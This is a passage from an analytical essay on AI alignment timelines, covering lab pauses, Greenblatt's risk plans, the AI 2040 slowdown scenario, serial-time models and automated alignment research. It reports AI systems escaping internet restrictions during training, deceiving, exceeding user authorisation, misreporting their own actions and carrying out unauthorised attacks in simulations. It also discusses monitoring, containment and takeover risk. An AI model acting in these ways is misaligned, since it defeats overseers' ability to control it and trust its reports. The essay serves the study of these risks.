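OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training, and held back a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had just insisted its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down, and that the difference might put the two companies on different release schedules. OpenAI accepted that disadvantage, but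 only after a public embarrassment had made carrying on as before damaging too.

OpenAI's monitoring seems to have improved. On 20 September, an agent in training got round its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Cutting detection time from a week to 15 minutes is the kind of learning optimists expect. But these are only the failures somebody noticed, and a capable agent might do a lot of harm in two and a half hours.

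The evidence about the models themselves is more mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within the limits of its task. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor. A model can therefore do better on its developer's alignment tests while doing worse on outside tests and becoming harder to supervise.

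The next version was worse on some of the measures that OpenAI had just improved. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it at the end of September after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking first. In some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done.

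GPT-6.1 Astra was also less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, a habit that OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that anything regarding safety and alignment involves a trade-off. If training a model to persist also makes it ignore limits, and training it to ask permission makes it give up, then the developer will lose some performance however much time it has. Human employees can be both persistent and honest, so the two don't obviously have to conflict, but nobody knows how much training it takes to get both in a model like this.

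The shelved model is better evidence of too little time than of a deep technical obstacle. The previous version had done better on the same kinds of behaviour, the tests caught the problem, and OpenAI had planned to release the new version within two months of the old one. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company will keep the underlying model and do more reinforcement learning on it, which suggests OpenAI expects further training to help. A fault that engineers can detect and train away belongs at the steam engine level of Olah's scale.

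Even so, the episode counts against the idea that alignment carries over from one model to the next without much work. If every new version needs fresh repairs, developers have to repeat the extra work each time, and it matters whether that work grows. A successor that was both persistent and honest after two or three months of further training would fit the optimists' view that the extra work is modest. If the repairs took longer with each model, or if the model only learned to give the right answers to OpenAI's testers, more time at the end of each project wouldn't be enough. Hubinger's worst case would look different from either, because the model would pass the tests and OpenAI would release it.

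## Chance of success as a function of lead time and political will

Two people can agree about how hard alignment is and still give very different probabilities of catastrophe if one expects a treaty and the other expects a race. They would discover that they agree about difficulty if each stated the risk at several levels of response, giving several points on the success curve instead of only *S*(*x*\*).

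### Greenblatt's five plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts possible futures by political will, meaning how hard governments and companies are trying to reduce the risk. There is also a Plan E. In the table, a takeoff is the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a handoff is the point when people let AIs take over the safety work.

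| Plan | Who acts | Time or effort that goes into safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years, with a slow and controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | One to three years of lead time |
| C | The leading AI company | Its lead of two to nine months, ending in a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly uninterested | A limited share of the company's computing power |
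| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing, so the priority is to raise political will |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, a July 2026 essay he gave feedback on, puts his figure for Plan D at about 45%. It describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to get safety measures adopted.

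Each plan corresponds to a value of *x*, and one minus the risk is roughly *S*(*x*). On these figures, going from almost no effort to one small team lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, and going from the small team to a ten-year international slowdown lowers it by another 38. The first step needs a few dozen people and some computers, while the second needs rival governments to cooperate for a decade. Greenblatt's curve therefore rises steeply at the start, where the measures need the least effort, whereas Yudkowsky's stays near zero until people have done almost all the work.

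Greenblatt concludes that people should mostly try to advance Plans C and D. This makes sense if those plans are much likelier than Plan A. The overall risk is the sum, over all the plans, of each plan's probability times its risk. Plan D's risk is 38 points higher than Plan A's, so moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the total by 3.8 points. If Plan D had a 50% chance, cutting its risk from 45% to 35% would lower the total by 5 points.

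The July 2026 essay objects that this treats political will as fixed, when people can also work to raise it. Its writer, who runs a think tank that does this work, tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

*The current bottleneck is political will not research* quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, on how his views have changed. Five years earlier, he thought solving misalignment needed some deep new insight. Now he thinks that about 40 things, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove much of the problem. But he has also become drastically more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies have the time or appetite to do. He now sees a higher chance of success for a given amount of lead time and political will, but expects less of both.

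### What a decade is supposed to buy

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Greenblatt is one of its six authors, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in extinction or in a few people holding power permanently.

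The new scenario starts from a world where superintelligence would arrive in 2030, and an agreement between the United States and China delays it to 2040. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from late July, Kokotajlo explains that the main policies are recommendations and nearly everything else is a prediction of what would happen if governments adopted them. The plan has four stages:

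1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move existing chips into data centres that both sides can inspect.
2. They stop AI development for about six months in 2029 while they set up the monitoring, and then allow progress at a limited pace. Companies have to publish their training methods and alignment techniques, though customers' conversations stay private.
3. In the mid-2030s they pause again, at AIs about as capable as the best human experts.
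4. Those AIs work on alignment until people trust the results enough to build a superintelligence. If that never happens, the pause can go on indefinitely.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the third stage doesn't require aligned AIs. Guards and monitoring keep the AIs inside their data centres, AIs from other companies and countries watch what they do, and human monitors investigate anything suspicious. He accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence. Early research would aim to make the AIs trustworthy enough to do honest alignment work, and people would rely on them for the rest only after that.

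Alexander writes of tens of billions of researcher-years of work. Even 10 billion would be about 37,000 times Roger's highest estimate for the whole problem. Kokotajlo imagines a billion AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people, which comes to 100 billion researcher-years every calendar year. He thinks they could plausibly solve alignment in a few years, but that a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough. Most of the value of Plan A's ten years therefore depends on whether AI labour can do this kind of research.

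Kokotajlo gives several reasons why a few months wouldn't be enough even with expert AIs. Misaligned AIs could hide their faults from quick tests. He also expects people to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps restart training with a different design, and these delays add up. Safe designs may also be less efficient. If a method that keeps an AI's reasoning readable needs ten times as much computing power, a world still building data centres can supply it after a year or two, while one that has stopped building them has to slow down tenfold.

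Plan A's authors give a 5–20% chance that it or something like it happens. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. Even if they do, he thinks the chance of total catastrophe is roughly 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He says that carrying out Plan A really well would probably solve alignment, but that, all things considered, "we are not going to solve these problems in time."

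One reason is that the agreement with China in the scenario begins in 2029, but Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. He now thinks that the US should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it, partly because a breakthrough could happen while the two governments are still negotiating.

He also thinks the most likely way for Plan A to fail is for regulators to approve a dangerous AI because they wrongly believe it is safe. He worries about this most in the first few years, before regulators and outside scientists have learned much. The second most likely failure, in his view, is that the agreement breaks down. Both are failures of institutions, so even the risk that remains under the best plan doesn't depend only on how hard alignment is. But regulators would approve dangerous AIs much less often if alignment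 were easy to check.

Greenblatt has become less optimistic about Plan A too. A footnote in *The current bottleneck is political will not research* gives his newer risk estimates, about 19% under Plan A and still about 45% under Plan D, so the slowdown now removes 58% of the risk instead of 84%. According to the footnote, the larger reduction requires a nearly ideal version of Plan A. He may therefore have changed his mind about how well governments would carry out the plan, not about alignment.

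### Asking other researchers for their curves

In an online discussion about whether to slow or shut down AI development, one supporter of a slowdown said the important question was how the "likelihood of alignment success" changes with years of lead time. The supporter's group was trying to survey the thinkers it most respected on this question. The supporter expected success to become substantially more likely as lead time increased from nothing to years or decades, and thought that only someone who very strongly believed current plans were doomed should pass up Plan A.

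The group doesn't seem to have published any results. A survey like this would be useful, but the answers would depend heavily on who it asked. People tend to respect thinkers who reason as they do, and a group that favours a ten-year slowdown might mostly hear from people who think the chance of success rises within ten years.

The spread of answers would also matter more than the average. Suppose half the respondents give a 90% chance of success after ten years because they think that is enough time, and the other half give 5% because they think people need forty. The average is about 48%, which none of them believes, and a policymaker who saw only the average would not know that respondents disagree about whether a short delay is enough.

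The survey would also have to say how people use the time. "Ten years of lead time" could mean ten years in which thousands of researchers study strong AIs under close supervision, or ten years in which nobody may train any AI. Respondents who imagined different scenarios could give different answers even if they agreed on how hard alignment is.

### Ten years or several decades

Some people want a much longer halt. The AI Futures Project calls this Plan S, for "shut it all down", and MIRI's proposed agreement is one version of it. The authors of *AI 2040* take it seriously but prefer ten years or so, and Alexander sets out the reasons in *Introducing Plan A*:

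- Agreements collapse. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- Someone could cheat. The project estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become dangerous.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so that eventually a university's computers could train a dangerous AI and nobody could enforce a ban.
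- Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue while people wait for the AI that might help with them.

These are all reasons to expect long delays to go wrong. They matter less to someone who thinks that ten years would achieve very little. Suppose an agreement has a chance *h* of collapsing each year, and that after a collapse everyone races again with a chance of success *s*₀. If people plan to build a superintelligence after *t* years, their overall chance of success is

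(1 − *h*)ᵗ *S*(*t*) + [1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ] *s*₀.

The first term covers worlds where the agreement lasts long enough, and the second covers worlds where it doesn't. The table applies this to two invented people who both think *h* is 5%. The first person uses Greenblatt's original figures for Plans D and A, and expects only a little more improvement after that. The second person thinks the curve stays low for a long time.

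| | Success in a race (*s*₀) | Success after 10 years, if the agreement lasts | Success after 30 years, if it lasts | Overall, planning for 10 years | Overall, planning for 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve rises early | 55% | 93% | 97% | 78% | 64% |
| Curve rises late | 2% | 5% | 50% | 4% | 12% |

They give the agreement the same chance of collapse, but the first person should plan for ten years and the second for thirty. The first would choose thirty only if the chance of collapse were below about 0.5% a year (an average life of 200 years). The second should try for thirty even though the agreement will probably collapse before then, because ten years is almost useless.

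The formula leaves out that researchers would keep what they had learned before a collapse, which makes delay better than the table suggests. But it also leaves out that if countries had gone on building data centres, they would race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. This is why *AI 2040* has each side hold the means to destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement fails.

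MIRI's Nate Soares is much closer to the second person. In a reaction that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares praises the scenario but doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects people who work on alignment with AIs to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be to abandon anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. On this view, more years and more AI labour don't help much while researchers keep using the same kind of AI. But he thinks Plan A could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thinks "has a shot".

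Supporters of a long halt therefore need to explain what would change during it. Yudkowsky hopes for more intelligent researchers, and a commenter on *AI 2040* gave the same answer when asked what people would do with the extra decades. The commenter suggested that we could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. Kokotajlo replied that raising the whole population's intelligence that much would be almost impossible in less than 30 years and still very unlikely in 60. He added that cleverer people might build superintelligence faster. A small group of unusually able researchers could be available sooner than a cleverer population, and might be enough if alignment depends on a few new ideas. The group would still need the rest of the world to keep the ban in place.

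The plans differ less than one would expect from the argument over them. Plan A allows an indefinite pause if alignment remains unsolved, and MIRI also wants people to build superintelligence eventually. One participant in the slowdown discussion saw a shutdown as Plan A with two or three more steps. Kokotajlo says he might switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that agreements can stay stable for decades, and he recommends it to anyone who is very afraid of mistakes by regulators. The main remaining dispute is whether to train stronger AIs in the early 2030s to help with the research, or to treat those AIs as part of the danger.

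### What the percentages measure

The 7%, 45% and 75% are one careful person's judgements, since nobody has data on how often civilisations survive after ten years of preparation. They may not be very firm, as the estimate of Plan A's risk rose from 7% to 19% within about nine months. Greenblatt has a good forecasting record, and Mowshowitz notes that he came second out of 413 entries in predicting AI progress for 2025. But those predictions could be checked within a year, and success at forecasting AI capabilities is limited evidence of skill at forecasting whether a superintelligence will obey.

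The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AIs. About ten of them began with the US and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. This is some evidence about how people behave when they start out willing to cooperate, but almost no evidence about how hard alignment is, because the person playing the AIs usually decides whether they are aligned.

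The percentages also measure slightly different things. Greenblatt estimates the chance of a takeover, while Kokotajlo's 15% is the chance of total catastrophe. If developers kept a misaligned AI under control forever, Greenblatt's measure would count that as success, although alignment would have failed. In one of the exercises, people solved alignment but the US president became a dictator. That also counts as success on Greenblatt's measure, though few people would call it a good outcome.

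A larger problem is that each plan assumes both a certain amount of time and a certain kind of society. Governments that negotiate and enforce a ten-year slowdown are probably also better than average at noticing risks and listening to scientists. Plan A's lower risk comes partly from the ten years and partly from the competence of those governments, and Greenblatt's figures don't separate the two.

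In the exercises, extra lead time barely improved the chance of success when players used it badly. In one, the countries restricted computing power for several years but didn't make companies disclose how they used what they had. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment research made little progress. A new administration then removed the restrictions, AI development accelerated rapidly, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo says something like this happened roughly twice.

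AI companies don't make full use of what they already know. SaferAI, which rates how well they manage risk, gives its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. It estimates that a company that copied the best practice of every other company would score 59%. Anthropic has also acknowledged more than once that it accidentally trained models against their written reasoning, which can teach them to hide bad intentions. A longer lead would give a company more chances to find such mistakes, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone looked for them.

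Political will may also be a sign that the problem is hard. In the exercises, leaders often ignored the danger until an incident, such as an AI escaping from its data centre, and then agreed to shut everything down, usually too late. If real governments behave like that, the strongest responses will tend to come after AIs have misbehaved badly. Plan A could then look riskier than it is, because people would adopt it mostly in the worst cases.

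One way to estimate the effect of time alone is to imagine a delay that nobody chose. Suppose an earthquake destroyed the factories that make most advanced AI chips, and rebuilding them took ten years. Companies would have as much time as in Plan A, but they would have the attitudes of Plan D and no agreement to share research. If Greenblatt thought the risk would then fall from 45% to 40%, most of Plan A's benefit must come from transparency, oversight and the AI labour it allows. If he thought it would fall to 20%, most must come from the extra time, and who secured the delay, or why, would matter much less.

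## Whether people, money or AI labour can replace serial time

An unplanned ten-year delay would help most if some alignment work takes years however many people do it. Person-year totals don't capture this, because fifty people working for two years and two people working for fifty years both count as 100 person-years. Pessimists such as Nate Soares treat labour and serial time as separate resources and think time is the scarce one. Optimists more often expect plenty of labour, including AI labour, to make up for a short deadline.

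### A problem that extra staff can't finish sooner

In 2022, Soares described a toy model in which solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year chunks that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four chunks that each take 25 consecutive years. Four people could work on these at the same time, but adding more people would not shorten any of them.

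| People | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 400 | 25 |
| 40,000 | 25 |

Forty people can finish in 25 years if four of them each take one of the 25-year chunks and the other 36 do the divisible work. Hiring more people doesn't shorten this. If society has only 20 years, it fails even with unlimited staff, because they could do all 900 divisible person-years but only 80 of the 100 serial ones, leaving alignment 98% done but unsolved. The serial work would have to go 1.25 times as fast to finish in 20 years, and 2.5 times as fast to finish in ten.

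A problem with the same total of 1,000 person-years but no long serial part would take 200 people five years. So "alignment needs 1,000 person-years" could describe a problem people could solve by 2031 or one they couldn't solve before 2051. Roger's estimate that the field has already done 3,600 to 27,000 person-years of work doesn't settle which it is, because it doesn't show how far anyone has got with the slowest part.

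Soares used the model to argue against research that advances alignment and AI capabilities together. In the model, if dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Work that brings it two years closer leaves too little time, even if it completes all 900 divisible person-years. Some researchers reply that alignment will be easier once they have a powerful AI to study, and that many more people will join near the end. Soares thinks those people would add researcher-years but not the calendar years that are also needed.

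Soares invented the numbers, but he has historical reasons for expecting long chunks of serial work. He thinks general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each needed someone to go away for years and rethink the basic concepts. In his view, technical fields also tend to form around slightly wrong ideas, and finding better ones can take a new generation, trained on the old ideas but young enough to drop them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he thinks five years is hopeless and even 25 is fast. But he thinks some of the work divides easily, since many people could study a model's cognition if they had good enough tools for looking inside it.

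One commenter objected that all his examples come from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually serial, while engineering speeds up a lot in wartime. A defender answered that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that society could use many engineers once somebody had invented the framework. COVID-19 vaccines fit this answer quite well, since the money arrived after the slow work on mRNA. But the answer assumes that alignment still lacks its framework, which Garriga-Alonso and other optimists deny.

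### Researchers who don't stack

Soares has also argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that an extra researcher does little to speed up the ones already there. In another of his toy models, every researcher with an original vision of the solution would succeed, but only after 30 years on their own path. After 20 years, a hundred of them would have put in 2,000 person-years without solving the problem.

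A commenter with experience of academia found this unsurprising. They estimated that between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 pairs of competent researchers see a new problem in a similar way and get on well enough to make each other more productive. Ten new researchers make 45 possible pairs, so on those odds the chance that at least one pair works well together is about 4–20%.

The best reply is that researchers' time doesn't have to add up if they are searching among different approaches. Nobody knows how long each approach will take, and some may take much less than 30 years. Suppose each has a 1% chance of succeeding within ten years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds in that time is about 10% with ten approaches, 63% with a hundred and 95% with three hundred. Extra people do save time here, because they make it more likely that somebody starts on an approach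 that works quickly.

Another commenter made the point with heavy-tailed returns, where a few attempts are worth far more than all the rest. If the chance that an attempt is worth more than *v* falls in proportion to *v*^(−α), the expected value of the best of *n* attempts grows roughly as *n*^(1/α). With α = 1.1, ten times as many attempts make the best one about eight times as good, which is close to the linear growth this commenter found in a simulation. With α = 2, they make it only about three times as good. If returns follow a bell curve instead, the best of ten attempts is typically 1.5 standard deviations above average and the best of a thousand only 3.2, so a wide search gains much less.

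The same commenter accepted that Soares is still right if every approach needs a minimum number of years to produce results. A wide search also requires someone to recognise the successful approach, which is easy with start-ups but may be very hard with rival theories of how to align a superintelligence. Yudkowsky thinks a billion dollars would produce mostly noise because of this difficulty.

Money can also free up some of a theorist's time. In a discussion of how to speed up serial work, people suggested paying someone to do the researcher's cooking and gardening, and keeping experts on call to answer questions. If theorists spend half their working time on things other people could do, delegating those things at most doubles their speed. In Soares's model, that cuts 25 years to 12.5, which is still too long for a ten-year deadline.

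### How much research a field can absorb

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, has published a broader version of the argument by its head of economics. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, begins by contrasting production with research. A company that doubles everything it uses to make robots can make at least twice as many. If it doubles a research team, the two halves may discover the same thing, and the second discovery is nearly worthless.

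Economists' models allow for some of this waste, but they usually assume that doubling the researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell thinks this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. He therefore proposes that the useful research effort is whichever is smaller:

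- the raw effort available, in people, AIs and computers
- the amount that current "parallelization technology" can divide up, coordinate and put back together

Raw effort has usually been below the ceiling. That could change when AIs do the research, because companies can copy an AI researcher very quickly. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, progress explodes as the usual models predict. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

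Trammell gives two reasons why more AIs don't remove the ceiling. Experiments contain steps that can't start until earlier ones finish, and only something like faster chips can shorten them. A million researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine their findings. AIs should be better at this than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share all their records, but he expects this to bring one large improvement without ending the problem. Copies also share their biases, and he suspects that quantum mechanics may have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein.

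*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a further reason, which is that a growing population of AI researchers would do the most divisible tasks first, so each remaining task would be harder to divide than the last. In Soares's model, AIs would quickly finish the 900 person-years and be left with the four long chunks.

Economists haven't settled how much bottlenecks matter. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere, and runaway growth follows within six years. It finds that bottlenecks don't prevent runaway growth if task automation advances fast enough. Trammell agrees that a ceiling might not even delay an explosion, and says hardly anybody has tried to measure it.

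He writes about technology in general and AI capabilities in particular, but nothing in his argument exempts alignment. If alignment research has a low ceiling, the billion AIs that Plan A would put to work may achieve little more than a million would. A low ceiling on capabilities research would be more welcome, because it would delay superintelligence. The outcome therefore depends on which of the two contains more serial work.

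Suppose alignment needs 25 more serial years and superintelligence needs 15. Society would have to halt work on superintelligence for ten years to let alignment catch up. If AI labour doubles the speed of both, they take 12.5 and 7.5 years, and the halt need last only five years. AI labour would make the coordination problem easier without removing it. But if superintelligence has almost no serial work left, AI labour could bring it forward by years while barely helping with alignment. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes the requirement as a race between two feedback loops, in which the safety loop must outpace or restrain the capabilities loop at every stage.

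The capabilities loop may already be speeding up. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #193* quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

### Faster thinking and better judgement

AI labour can do more than add to the headcount. At the speed Kokotajlo imagines, 100 times as fast as people, AIs could do 25 years of pure thought in three months. The weak point is any part of the work that consists of waiting for something else, such as a training run. If a share *f* of the serial work is waiting that nobody can speed up, the long chunks take

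25 × [*f* + (1 − *f*)/100] years.

The work takes 5.2 years if waiting makes up 20% of it (*f* = 20%), and 12.6 years if waiting makes up 50%. Ten years is enough only if waiting makes up less than about 40%. Soares's examples are mostly thinking, so on this calculation they support the case for AI labour, if an AI can do that kind of thinking at all.

Researchers can also get by with fewer rounds of experiments if they choose better experiments, a skill called research taste. *TasteVal* (2026) measures AI systems' taste against that of human experts and puts the result into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The share of simulations in which improvements in taste alone cause runaway progress then rises from 51% to 88%. The paper calls these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". They also concern capabilities research, where an AI can find out fairly soon whether its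 judgement was good.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested AI labour on alignment directly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults were:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs
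- jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in material the model reads
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, passed a code check by a monitoring model, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and posted the result on a shared forum. The agents couldn't see the test questions or train the target on a stronger model's answers.

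Chen and colleagues measured success by the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score).

They scored each fault using the geometric mean of three to five benchmarks, so scoring zero on any one makes the total zero. A method that closed 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks would score zero, although its ordinary average is 50%. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

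According to Anthropic, the agents reduced all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also helped in almost every case in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Twenty-eight human researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea that passed the check for damage to the model's abilities scored above zero. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

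Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't see their results and revise their ideas. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is partly luck. Chen and colleagues see the study as evidence for dividing the work so that people choose the benchmarks, AIs find promising methods, and people refine those methods. They add that researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have done better.

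These caveats matter most for the most striking figures. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the people closed 20%. The 85% averages the best result from each of several runs, while the 20% averages six people's single attempts. Anthropic also says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller advantage.

The study offers some evidence on whether researchers' efforts add up. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from the sycophancy experiment, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. That suggests the agents build on each other's work, though each condition was a single run. They may do so partly because they think alike, since 98% of their proposals on sycophancy used the same published technique. Giving them a human idea to start from made no difference on average.

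Five agents making 150 attempts between them make about 30 each. At half an hour of training per attempt, that fits into two days. If a fault appeared only after a week of continuous work, 30 rounds would take about seven months. Extra agents could shorten that only by running rounds in parallel, which would give up the chance to learn from earlier ones. Chen and colleagues expect something like this with harder faults, and worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capabilities.

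### Aligning a stronger successor

The same study includes a small test of using one model to align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for two and a half days, but the comparison favours Sonnet 5 because it optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the scores, while Anthropic's training also had to deal with many other faults.

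In March 2026, *A3*, by Zhang, Sleight and Benton, described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. In April, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days and the AIs scored 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. A score of 1 means that the stronger model reaches its full ability. The winning method then made no significant difference when applied to one of Anthropic's production models. By August, the agents' methods were carrying over to larger models more reliably, though nobody has yet checked whether the gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

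### Work that nobody can check

Chen and colleagues chose these ten faults partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. If a fault is new, or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. An early version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title replaces "reliably" with "well-characterized", which is more accurate.

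Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute think this is the main weakness of the plan. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the plan could fail even if the AIs aren't trying to sabotage anything. Somebody has to combine all the research into an estimate of whether the next model is safe. That involves judging how well test results from a weak model apply to a strong one, and people are systematically bad at such judgements.

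AI labour could make errors in alignment research harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so ten papers that seem to confirm each other may all depend on one false assumption. The volume of work also puts pressure on reviewers to hurry. Physicists have recovered from shared errors, such as their belief in an invisible medium that carried light, because later experiments exposed them. Alignment researchers may not discover a shared error until a misaligned superintelligence is released.

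Capabilities researchers can mostly train a model, score it and try again. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* argues that feedback is harder to get in alignment, because the more directly a test shows what an AI would do with real power, the less safe it is to run. AI labour may therefore finish the measurable part of alignment quickly and bring superintelligence closer, but leave the rest of alignment about as slow as before.

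Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (October 2026) tested twelve models on 64 software and research tasks with some requirements left unstated. The leading models kept 56–81% of their full-instruction score on software tasks but only 30–66% on research tasks. Four attempts with feedback brought them to 87% of the maximum on software and 57% on research. Breaking an unstated software requirement tends to produce an error that an agent can see when it runs the program, whereas an experiment with a badly chosen control group still runs.

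However, work that is easy to check isn't always easy to divide. A proof may take one mathematician ten years to find and another a week to check. If the long chunks in Soares's model end in something like a proof, fast AIs could shorten them a great deal, and people could trust the result. Alignment theorists prove theorems, but whether a theorem describes the AI a company has built is also a matter of judgement.

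Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that much alignment work looks like ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He accepts that conceptual work is harder to evaluate, because having humans think about it is a weak test. But he expects automated experimental research to help automate the rest, since AIs could do a huge amount of testing of methods for supervising other AIs.

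This is a reasonable hope, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test it. Researchers could give an AI problems that experts can judge and check whether non-experts reach the right answer with its help. They could also test the AI on completed research projects whose results appeared after its training data ends. If supervision methods worked in these tests, people would have some reason to trust them on questions where nobody knows the answer, though that would still mean extrapolating from questions that human experts can settle.

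The steps in Carlsmith's plan also have to happen in order. People have to trust the AIs that run experiments before they rely on the supervision methods those AIs develop, and they have to trust those methods before they accept conceptual work that only the methods can check. More AIs can shorten the research within each step, but they can't do much to shorten the time people need to convince themselves that the previous step worked, unless people let the AIs decide that too.

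## How much funding, access and time alignment research receives

Before people can trust one generation of AIs to build the next, they need staff, money, time and models to study. These inputs make up *x*\*, the level of supply, and rough figures exist for some of them up to December 2026. An input may add effort to the same problem, change which methods researchers can try, or change how dangerous AI is by the time they finish.

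### People and money

Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked in technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Roger's person-year estimates started from this headcount. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

McAleese listed organisations that focus on the safety of advanced AI or contribute significantly to it, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each one do such work. This leaves out academics who do relevant research without calling it AI safety. A commenter from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center had about 18 technical staff, not the ten listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing. The non-technical total may be too high, since some of the institutes counted also study ethics and the humanities. The 600 is best read as the number of people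 at organisations known for AI safety, and the true amount of technical work is probably larger.

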